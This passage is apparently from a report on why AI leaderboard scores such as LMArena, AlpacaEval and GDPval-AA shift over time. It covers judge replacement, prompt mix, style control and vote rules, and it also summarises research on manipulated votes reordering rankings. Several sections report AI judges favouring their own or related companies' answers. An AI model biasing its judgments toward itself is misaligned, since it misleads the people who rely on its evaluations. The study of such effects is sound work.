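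LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the study's authors worked. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants and the permanent publication of every result. Arena has adopted neither proposal and still shares private test results only with the developer. Since September 2025, however, it has marked the score of a model first tested privately as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its public release.

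An excess of about 10 points could decide who is first on a given day, but is small beside the rise of more than 400 points in Arena's top scores since 2023. Training models on Arena's own data could matter more. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data that differed in how much came from Arena. They then measured its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an AI judge:

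| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 rating points against this opponent, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Also, 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so data from one month helps developers prepare models for the next.

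LMArena objected that an AI judge's verdicts on 500 fixed prompts don't represent human votes on the live site. The 200 points therefore can't be applied to Arena. The experiment still shows how a rating could change in meaning even when it is calculated correctly. If developers have tuned their models more closely to Arena's prompts over the years, a newer model could score higher than an older one of equal general ability.

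### How few votes can change the order

Even with a fixed pool of models, the order at the top can depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result.

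In the dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to move one version of GPT-4 above another. Both votes were losses by the version that moved up, against much weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a surprising loss affects a rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, but for a model with 5,000 votes, removing one would still raise the rating by less than a quarter of a point. The two versions must therefore have been almost level before the votes were removed.

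Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three votes in the same dataset could also change the leader. They then tested a stricter condition, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one and end up with a confidence interval entirely above it. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, this required removing 19 votes instead of two. Across their datasets, the stricter condition required about 13 times as many changes on average. They chose the most damaging votes each time, whereas 30 random changes left the order of the whole list almost unchanged.

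This sensitivity isn't specific to language models. Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked basketball team by removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust: changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better judges and prompts explain this. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves fewer close rivals, so vote quality may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

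Adding votes can also change the ranking, as removing them does. Huang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues showed that such votes can help a model without involving it, because a vote between two of its rivals changes the rivals' scores. They estimate that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard, with more than 5 million votes, is therefore harder to manipulate than Arena's smaller leaderboards.

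Ranks on the smaller lists are also more uncertain to begin with. In October 2026, according to Sargent and colleagues, the first-placed model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th within the margin of error. However, the few votes that reorder such closely matched models barely change their scores, so the order at the top can be fragile even if the gap of several hundred points between the models of 2023 and those of 2026 is reliable.

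## What happens when the reference model or the AI judge is replaced

Adding a model to Arena usually changes the existing scores only slightly, but replacing the reference model on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard changes every win rate at once. Operators often replace the AI judge in the same update, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change comes from each replacement.

### Why reference models wear out

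The precision that a benchmark loses as models pull away from its reference is easy to calculate. For a model with win rate w over n prompts, luck gives the measured win rate a standard error of

√(w × (1 − w) / n)

On the Elo curve, a small change in the win rate is worth 174 / (w × (1 − w)) times as many points. The standard error of the model's lead over the reference is therefore

174 / √(n × w × (1 − w))

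With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this gives:

| Win rate | Lead in points | Standard error of the win rate | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.8 percentage points | 12.2 points |
| 95% | 512 | 0.8 | 28.1 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.35 | 61.5 |

The win rate becomes more precise near 100%, but the lead becomes less precise because it depends on the ratio of wins to losses. At 99%, a model loses only about 8 of the 805 battles, and that number varies by chance by about plus or minus 3. Losing 5 battles instead of 8 would add more than 80 points to the lead. To measure the lead as precisely at 99% as at 50%, the benchmark would need about 20,000 prompts.

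Judging errors also distort ratings more near the top, and using more prompts doesn't remove them. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 2% of battles, a model that should win 99% of them wins about 97%, and its rating lead falls from 798 points to about 606.

A stronger reference restores precision to the scores of new models but reduces it for old ones. A model that wins only 1% of its battles against the new reference has the same standard error of 61.5 points. Only models of intermediate strength get precise scores against both references, so they are best for connecting the two versions.

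### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval began in 2023 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the previous year, as its reference and GPT-4 as its judge. By the end of 2023, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had 97.7%. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 kept the same prompts but made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference and the judge. It also began to score each answer by the judge's probability of preferring it, instead of as a win or loss.

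The developers had saved the models' answers, so the new judge could compare them with the new reference model's answers. The new leaderboard therefore included many old models. GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% on the old leaderboard to 23.6% on the new one, although its answers had not changed.

In March 2024 the developers added a correction for length, because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. They fitted a regression of roughly this form:

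log-odds of winning = model effect + length effect + prompt effect

They then calculated the win rate each model would have if its answers were as long as the reference's. This needed no new battles, so they could apply it to every model on the list. To test the correction, they asked GPT-4 Turbo for shorter or longer answers than usual. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it, so the correction removed most of the effect of length.

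Arena-Hard changed its prompts, reference model and judge all at once. Its first version, from April 2024, had 500 prompts, with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The second version, a year later, had 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. It used OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference for the difficult prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones, and the developers published results with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

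Some older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appear on both lists. But the prompts, reference and judge all changed together, so comparing a model's two scores doesn't isolate the effect of each change. Isolating those effects would require running the missing combinations, such as the old prompts and reference with the new judge.

### GDPval-AA

GDPval is a set of professional tasks published by OpenAI, in which a model has to produce documents, spreadsheets or other finished files. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for a pairwise benchmark called GDPval-AA. AI judges compare two models' files for the same task, and a joint fit turns the verdicts into ratings. The benchmark has no single reference model, but its fixed point and judges changed repeatedly in 2026, as the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* records:

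| 2026 | Fixed point of the scale | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| January | Original scale | Gemini 3 Pro, later Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| June (v2) | Human experts' work at 1000 | Panel of three models |
| September (v2) | Re-anchored | Panel updated to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| September (v2.1) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Same updated panel |

The June version also changed the test itself. It let models take 250 steps per task instead of 100 and gave them more software, so files produced under the old conditions could not show how a model would do under the new ones. Version 2.1 changed only how the company calculates the scale, which requires no new files. At least one old model has a score on this latest version. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

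Scores also moved between these updates. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1818 at the June launch and roughly 1756 in July, on the same scale. Part of the drop could be explained by chance having raised the June rating. The anchor may also have contributed, because a lead of about 800 points over the human experts is hard to estimate. When new results shift that estimate, the scores of all the top models shift together.

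In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had improved its sampling and re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable as new models joined. The DeepSeek anchor in v2.1 is much closer to the top. Claude Opus 5.5, which led in late November with a rating of 1866, should beat the anchor about 82% of the time, so the top scores depend less on lopsided comparisons. The disadvantage is that a rating of 1000 is no longer defined as the level of expert work.

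Version 2.1 also changed the size of the unit. It uses a Crowd-BT model, which allows for judges' mistakes. In the standard form of this model, if p is the Bradley–Terry chance that the first answer is better and q is the chance that the judge reports the better one, then

P(judge picks first) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons and the judge is right 90% of the time. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the model's estimated chance of being better to 87.5% and its lead from 241 points to 338. Artificial Analysis estimates judge quality from past verdicts and notes that the new method mostly preserves the order of the models. But the gaps between models change, so subtracting a constant won't convert v2 scores into v2.1 scores.

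Until October 2026, GDPval-AA ratings also counted towards the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. According to systems-analysis.ru, the index used the rating each model had on the day the model was added, and converted it to a percentage on a scale where 500 was 0% and 2500 was 100%. Claude Fable 5's June rating therefore counted as 66%, and its July rating would have counted as 63%. The benchmark had a weight of 20%, so the difference is about 0.6 index points. Freezing the ratings stops published index scores from moving, but models added at different times keep whatever errors their ratings had on those days.

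### Linking old scores to new ones

Test designers have the same problem when they replace an exam. Candidates from two years can't be compared by their marks alone, because one exam may have been harder. Designers therefore repeat some questions in both exams, or have one group of people take both. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but get lower marks overall, the new exam is harder. Test designers call a conversion between the two exams' scores "equating" only if it makes the scores interchangeable, which requires both exams to measure the same abilities with about the same precision. "Linking" also covers looser conversions.

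On a leaderboard, models scored on both versions can do the same job. The simplest conversion has a stretch and a shift:

new score = stretch × old score + shift

Suppose three frozen models have these scores:

| Model | Old version | New version | Converted from old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 910 | 902 |
| B | 1200 | 1050 | 1067 |
| C | 1400 | 1240 | 1232 |

The score rises by 400 points from A to C on the old version and by 330 on the new one, so the stretch is 330/400 = 0.825. The average falls from 1200 to about 1067, so the shift is 1067 − 0.825 × 1200 = 77. The converted scores differ from the three actual scores by 8 to 17 points, which chance could easily explain. A retired model that scored 1300 on the old version would therefore score about 1150 on the new one.

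The third model is necessary because a straight line always fits two models' scores perfectly. On GDPval-AA's original scale, for example, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 in early June 2026. On the v2 scale, they scored 1638 and 1531. The gap between them shrank from 121 to 107 points, which implies a scale factor of 0.88. But each score on the original scale had a margin of error of about 25 to 40 points, so the unit may not have changed.

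Converting scores with only a shift, or with a shift and a stretch, gives similar results near the two linking models but very different results further away. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 1452 on the original scale, converts to about 1207 with only a shift and 1251 with both. GPT-4o, which scored 348, converts to about 103 with only a shift and 274 with both. The linking models need to cover the whole range of scores to be converted, and two models from the top of the list don't. Systems-analysis.ru describes the two scales as not comparable.

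AlpacaEval's leaderboards contain enough models to test a conversion. Besides GPT-4, both versions list Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat. Turning their win rates into leads gives:

| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% (+522) | 23.6% (−204) | −726 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 94.1% (+480) | 29.7% (−150) | −630 |
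| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.7% (+440) | 13.9% (−317) | −757 |

If the update had only changed the reference from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo, all three leads would have fallen by the same amount, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over text-davinci-003. That lead was 651 points, based on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on the first version. The three leads instead fell by between 630 and 757 points. Each drop has a standard error of about 30 points, so chance doesn't easily explain the 127-point difference between the smallest and the largest.

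Stretching the scores doesn't help either, because Yi was behind GPT-4 on the first version and ahead of it on the second. Length is a likely reason, since Yi's answers were on average more than 50% longer than GPT-4's, and correcting for length put GPT-4 ahead again, 38.1% to 27.2%. The second version apparently rewarded long answers more than the first, so its scores measure a somewhat different quality. A single conversion formula for all models would make the score too high for one of these two models and too low for the other.

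Linking old scores to new ones works best when an update changes only one thing and the linking models differ in style, strength and developer. When only the judge or the reference has changed, saved answers are better than newly generated ones, because a hosted model may have changed in the meantime. If the converted scores of some models are far from their actual scores, the operator has to rerun the old models. Any model no longer available keeps only its old score.

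### The judge as part of the instrument

AlpacaEval's scores changed partly because its judge changed. To measure the effect of the judge alone, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI models judge the same 4,000 Arena battles among nine systems. Each battle already had a human vote. Each judge saw every pair of answers once in each order, and the study counted the result as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

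They then ranked the nine systems separately by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. The first column of results below shows how many of the 36 pairs each judge put in the opposite order to the human ranking, calculated from the correlation between the two rankings. The second column shows how many of the judge's clear preferences agreed with the human votes, among the 23 directly compared pairs for which those votes showed a clear preference.

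| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Clear preferences that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Replacing Haiku with Luna as the judge would reverse the order of at least 13 of the 36 pairs, even with the same prompts and answers. The two larger Anthropic models were also further from the human ranking than Haiku, which is smaller and cheaper. Han and Kim caution that this makes Haiku's verdicts closer to voters' preferences, not more correct. Still, updating a judge to a more capable model, as benchmark operators routinely do, can move a leaderboard away from the human ranking it is meant to predict.

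Collecting more verdicts would not have solved the problem. With samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna could not reliably reproduce the human preference for 16 of the 23 pairs, while human votes settled all of them. Checking one judge against another helped only partly. When Haiku and Luna both clearly preferred the same system, they were right in seven of eight cases, but the other 15 comparisons remained undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one that both got wrong.

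The study covers only nine systems, so random disagreement could have produced rank correlations as low as the ones observed. The rankings alone therefore don't prove that the judges have systematic preferences. Comparing how often judges and voters favoured each company's systems gives stronger evidence. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Changing the judge can therefore raise one company's models and lower another's, and shifting or stretching the whole scale can't correct this.

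Other differences between judges are easier to correct. Kargi and Salinas found that the gaps between AI-judged ratings are too wide because the usual fit counts narrow wins as full wins. Their judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, but the fit treats an average of 9 against 8 the same as 8 against 2.

Their remedy is to turn each score difference s into a probability before fitting the ratings:

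P(first answer is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The constant β describes how strongly a difference in a judge's scores predicts human preferences. With calibrated probabilities, ratings differed from human ones by 17.9 points on average across 55 models, compared with 28 to 63 points before calibration. An operator who changes judges could put the old and new judges on the human scale by estimating β for each on the same human-voted battles. This is another form of linking, with battles as the common items. It corrects the size of the rating gaps but not a judge's preference for a particular company's models.

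### Judges that prefer their own answers

In a study Arena published on 30 September 2026, Han and Kim reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most also favoured answers from closely related models. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

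A judge's preference for its own answers could have a large effect on its rating. If people choose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, a 70% increase raises that to 68%, adding about 200 rating points. On a benchmark with a separate reference model, this affects only the battles of the judge's own entry. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge was also the reference, so every battle included one of its own answers. If its preference were equally strong against every opponent, it would lower all the other models' leads over the reference by the same amount without changing their order. Replacing the judge and reference would then remove that reduction, and the higher scores could look like progress.

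Gemini 2.5's score on Arena-Hard depends heavily on the judge. The 79.0% win rate that Kargi and Salinas cite comes from Gemini 2.5 judging its own answers, but its win rate is 49.1% when GPT-4.1 is the judge. In rating points, the first is a lead of 230 over the reference and the second is a deficit of 6. An obvious explanation is that Gemini favors its own answers, but GPT-4.1 may also have favored the reference, which on the difficult prompts was another OpenAI model. Determining which judge is further from people's preferences would require human votes on the same answers.

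A judge that often chooses its own answers may be unbiased, because those answers may be better. Arena's comparison with human votes on the same battles addresses this objection, but other explanations remain. For example, a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model, including itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in the usual way of measuring self-preference and estimated that correcting it could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. Part of the reported self-preference may therefore be ordinary misjudgment. The cause matters less for comparisons over time, because both self-preference and misjudgment can change when the judge is replaced.

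A judge's bias also seems to depend on the type of question it is asked. On a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis had three models from different companies check answers against fixed criteria and found minimal bias towards their own companies' models. Checking a specific criterion, such as whether a memo mentions a particular clause, leaves less room for preference than choosing the better of two memos. Artificial Analysis also uses a panel for GDPval-AA, where a randomly chosen member decides each comparison. This reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, but replacing the panel still changes the overall mix.

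AI judges now affect leaderboards based on human votes as well. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has shown calibrated automatic scores for new models while their human votes accumulate. A model's score can therefore change in its first weeks because human votes have replaced the automatic score, so a historical chart would need to mark the source of each score.

Linking two judges requires both to assess the same answers, which is impossible once the old judge is gone. Kargi and Salinas note that most leaderboards rely on closed models, which their developers can withdraw or update without notice. GDPval-AA lost its first judge when Google retired the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. An operator can store a judge with published weights and run it again years later, even on battles involving models newer than the benchmark.

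## How changes in prompts, interface and vote rules move Arena scores

Arena relies on visitors to write prompts and vote on the answers, so an operator can't repeat the same judging later, as it could with a stored AI judge. Since 2023, visitors have changed what they ask, and the site has changed what it shows them and which votes it counts. Each of these changes can move a model's score even if the model stays the same.

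### The mix of prompts

Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts but only 45% of all others. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A's overall win rate is

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 45% = 52.5%

which corresponds to a lead of 17 points. If coding grows to 60% of prompts, A's win rate rises to 60% and its lead to 70 points, though both models are the same as before and voters still judge each kind of prompt as they did. Even if A is the anchor, B's score falls by 53 points.

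On Arena the change would appear gradually, because the site fits old and new votes together. With equal numbers of votes from the two periods, A's lead would be 44 points, which is wrong for both periods. The lead would keep growing as more votes arrived, so A would seem to improve slowly on a chart.

If each prompt is labeled by type, a leaderboard can correct for this by weighting the votes so that coding always counts for 30%. A's lead is then 17 points in both periods. The correction works only if the labels mean the same thing throughout and the prompts within each category stay similar. If visitors start asking for whole applications instead of short scripts, A may no longer win 70% of coding battles.

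### Real shifts and shifts in labelling

The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time. LMArena's July 2025 analysis covered votes from 17 April to 25 July and compared those cast before and after it launched a new interface on 27 May. The shares of coding prompts and of prompts classed as hard rose substantially, with hard prompts reaching about a third of the total. The shares of mathematics, creative writing and instruction following (prompts with explicit requirements for the answer) fell.

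The fall in instruction following was largely an artefact of LMArena replacing Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as the model that assigns prompts to categories. LMArena had tested candidates on a small set of prompts, counting a category as correct if at least two of four larger models chose it. For instruction following, DeepSeek V3 wrongly included fewer prompts than Llama 3 70B but also missed more that belonged in the category.

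Replacing the labeller can produce a large apparent shift in a category's share of prompts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts belong in a category. The old labeller finds 270 of them and wrongly adds 130 others, giving a share of 40%. On the same prompts, the new labeller finds 180 and wrongly adds 20, giving a share of 20%.

Using one labeller to classify the prompts from both periods would separate changes in the prompts from the effect of replacing the labeller. If the new labeller classified 20% of the April prompts and 18% of the July prompts as instruction following, the real decline would be about 2 percentage points, not 22. LMArena attributes only the fall in instruction following to the replacement, but the same model also assigns other categories, so the replacement could explain part of their change too.

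Errors in labelling prompts by category do not affect the overall text scores, which count every vote regardless of label. They do affect the category leaderboards, and they would distort a correction that holds the prompt mix fixed. In October 2025, for example, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code, such as text with markdown formatting, from its coding category. It relabelled the old data by the same rule, so the category shrank for all periods at once.

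### The new interface and follow-up votes

The interface of May 2025 was a complete rebuild. When LMArena introduced the test version, it said users had complained that the old site was slow and prone to errors, especially on phones and at busy hours. It said it had also improved voting and the flow of conversations. A site that works better on phones may attract different visitors with different questions. Comparing scores from before and after 27 May therefore measures the combined effect of many changes.

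LMArena could isolate one of these changes because it numbered the votes within each conversation. On the new site, a visitor who has voted and seen the models' names can continue the conversation with two new models. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes were second or later votes in a conversation, and one conversation had 118.

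Arena scores count both first votes and later ones. When LMArena compared these scores with scores from first votes alone, the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model. They also noticeably lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. For example, if a model wins 60% of first votes but only 50% of later ones, and later votes make up 30% of the total, its overall win rate is 57% and its lead drops from 70 points to 49.

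The Gemini models' losses seem to come partly from continuing another model's text. When LMArena kept only follow-up battles in which the previous winner was also a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from first to second votes became much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's became smaller still. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the visitors in those battles had just preferred a Gemini answer and may have liked its style. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later votes than in first ones, which LMArena interpreted as strength in longer conversations.

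People hold long conversations with chatbots, so counting follow-up votes may make the scores more useful. But a model that left the site before 27 May never had to take over a conversation from another, possibly dissimilar model, so its score doesn't measure how well it would have done that.

### Style control

Another change concerned what a score is supposed to measure. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. It resembles AlpacaEval's length correction, but is part of the Bradley–Terry fit:

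log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + style effects

The style effects cover differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit measures length as a proportion:

length difference = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. If a length difference of 1 is worth 120 points in the fit, an answer twice as long as its opponent's gains 40 points. A model that always writes twice as much as its opponent and leads by 60 points in the ordinary fit would then lead by only 20 with style control.

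Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tied for first place on hard prompts when style was controlled for. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively than older ones.

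Style control can remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which may also make it better. The fit can't show whether voters preferred the answer for its length or its explanation. If newer models' answers are longer partly because they explain more and partly for reasons that don't improve them, scores without style control may overstate the models' progress and scores with it may understate it.

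Style control began as an optional view and later became the default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for the switch, so it probably happened earlier. On 26 August 2025, Arena made an exception for the search leaderboard and fitted its scores without style control, because style affected votes differently there.

The history that Arena released in April 2026 has versions with and without style control for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. A reader who follows one version throughout avoids the break between them, but one who collects default scores from old screenshots does not. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy (*Product Changelog*, 2026), so a model's "Arena score" can now be any of several numbers.

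LMArena used style control to estimate how style affects votes and found that the effects were fairly stable over time. A new preference among voters for long or heavily formatted answers is therefore unlikely to have caused the score changes between April and July 2025.

### Which votes count

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site has logged all changes to its leaderboard methods in the changelog since July 2025. These are the changes to text scores that matter most for comparisons over time, along with the new interface and a restriction that affected other leaderboards:

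| Date | Change | Votes it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Follow-up votes on new pairs of models | New votes |
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and questions about a model's identity | All votes, more consistently from January 2026 |
| 23 July 2025 | Less weight for battles between frequently shown pairs | All votes |
| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | All votes, more consistently from January 2026 |
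| 13 January 2026 | New data pipeline with more consistent filters | All votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Inclusion of battles started inside ordinary chats | Votes from March 2026 onwards |
| 12 July 2026 | Restriction of Claude Fable 5's scores on four other leaderboards | Its votes from 1 July 2026 onwards |

Arena's July 2025 filters limit the number of battles kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which excludes about 10% of all votes. The filters also remove questions that could reveal which model is answering, such as "What is your name?", which account for less than another 4%. Scores would change for any model that does unusually well or badly on very popular prompts.

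When Arena rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026, it said it now applied its filters more consistently across all votes than before. It reported minimal changes in the rankings, but warned of larger changes in score for models and leaderboards with few votes. Older models that left the site early are the most susceptible to these changes, and comparisons over long periods depend on them.

Since March 2026, Arena had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting votes from these battles on 12 May, and over the following month it gradually added those cast between March and May. The new battles include the earlier conversation as context, and more of them involve long queries, hard prompts, coding and instruction following.

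The new battles also contain no ties, because Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote. The lack of ties alone can widen rating gaps. In the earlier example, a model with 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties leads by 108 points. If one vote in five comes from battles without ties, and decisive votes split as before, its lead grows to about 117. Harder prompts probably widen the gaps too. When Arena introduced a category of expert-level prompts in 2025, it noted that they separated the models more sharply. Part of any widening after May 2026 may therefore come from the new battles.

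Arena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + style effects + position effect + same-company effect

The position effect is the less serious of the two, since the site can place each model on either side equally often. The same-company effect doesn't average out. Visitors choose which model to use in a direct chat, so a company whose models are popular in direct chats would have an advantage in more battles. A single term corrects for the average advantage, but the follow-up votes of 2025 suggest that the advantage differs between companies. If it is larger than average for Gemini models, some of it remains in their scores after the correction.

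The last entry in the table concerns Claude Fable 5, which Arena added to several leaderboards in June 2026. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog, but this would make sense if the product behind the name had changed. The June and late-July scores on those four leaderboards share no votes, even though they appear under the same name. The change did not include the text leaderboard.

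### The update of 18 November 2026

A more recent "methodology update", dated 18 November 2026, concerns Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in working sessions, such as whether the user approves the result, and doesn't use pairwise votes. Readers could easily mistake it for a change to all of Arena's scores, because the banner advertising it on a page by Arena (2026) also offers information about methods "across all arenas".

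According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the changelog on a site that collects software announcements, Arena introduced new agent indexes, retired one of the measured signals and tied the scores to a set of established models. The last change is meant to stop a model's score from falling when the average of the field rises. Using several models instead of one also reduces the effect of an error in any single model's estimate on the zero point.

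The entry lists no change to the text leaderboard. The next day, Arena added Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra to it. New battles could still have moved old text scores slightly, but there is no sign that a new method did.

### Two kinds of break

When Arena applies a new rule to all past votes, that rule leaves the models on the current list comparable with one another, but their scores are not directly comparable with those on earlier lists. The published history keeps each list under its publication date, so an unchanged model might have 1300 on the last list before the change and 1310 on the first one after it. Anyone comparing an old model's score from the earlier list with a new model's score from the later one has to allow for those 10 points. Taking both scores from the later list avoids the problem.

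Arena introduced best- and worst-case ranks in November 2025 without changing any scores or confidence intervals, so a new method does not always create a break in the scores.

Recalculating old results can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public leaderboards that grade AI agents automatically. Regrading saved runs with a newer version of the grader reordered one leaderboard, even though the update was a correct, announced fix. In another case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 percentage points without an error message. Liu recommends that operators keep the grader version constant and publish the differences whenever they regrade.

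A rule that applies only from a certain date creates a break within the current list, where it is harder to see. Suppose model X leads model Y by 40 points and retires before follow-up votes begin. Model Z arrives later and leads Y by 50 points. Its lead would be only 20 points in first votes, but follow-up votes widen it because Y is bad at continuing other models' conversations. The joint fit then puts Z 10 points above X, although Z would be 20 points below X in first votes alone. X's lead over Y might also have grown if X had stayed to receive follow-up votes.

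The strengths and weaknesses of the models that were active on both sides of a change therefore affect the comparison between older and newer models. If the main links across May 2025 had been Gemini models, which lost points from follow-up votes, newer models would look too strong beside those that had already retired, whereas they would look too weak if the main link had been Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arena has many links, so these errors partly cancel, but they may not cancel completely.

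Researchers can repair some of these breaks if they have the right records. The dataset that LMArena released in July 2025 gives the position of each vote in its conversation, so researchers can fit scores to first votes only and compare them with votes from the old interface. Arena also knows which battles began inside direct chats and could publish a version of the text scores that excludes them. A change in the site's general layout can't be corrected this way, because every later vote comes from the new layout.

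Renaming models causes a simpler kind of error. In March 2026, Arena gave an older version of xAI's image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the undated name for the latest version. On the text leaderboard, it renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat and trinity-large to trinity-large-preview. A program that tracks models by name would join the two versions of grok-imagine-image into one curve and treat the two text models as if new models had replaced them.

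When Arena makes future changes, it could publish the scores of all frozen models under both the old and new rules on the day of the switch. Readers could then check whether multiplying the old scores by one constant and adding another is enough to convert them. If the scores of particular models moved in different directions, as they did with follow-up votes, readers would at least know which comparisons the change had affected and by how many points.

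## Whether human voters keep the same standard

Even if prompts, interface and rules stayed the same, voters could change their minds about what counts as a good answer. Someone who had used only the chatbots of early 2023 might accept an answer that they would reject a year later, after using better ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether this happened on Arena.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

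Chen and colleagues used a log of battles that LMSYS released in August 2024. For each battle, the log gives the two models, the vote, the time, some features of the prompt and a scrambled code for the voter's network address, but not the text of the prompt or answers. The study period runs from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added the "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. Of the 129 models in the log, 33 were dated snapshots and 73 had published weights. The researchers treated these 106 as frozen and excluded the other 23, whose names could refer to changing products. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

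A "both are bad" vote is an absolute verdict, since it compares the answers with a standard in the voter's head. Picking one answer is a relative verdict. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who sees answers of quality a and b and has an acceptance threshold r:

vote "both are bad" if a and b are both below r

otherwise, pick the better answer

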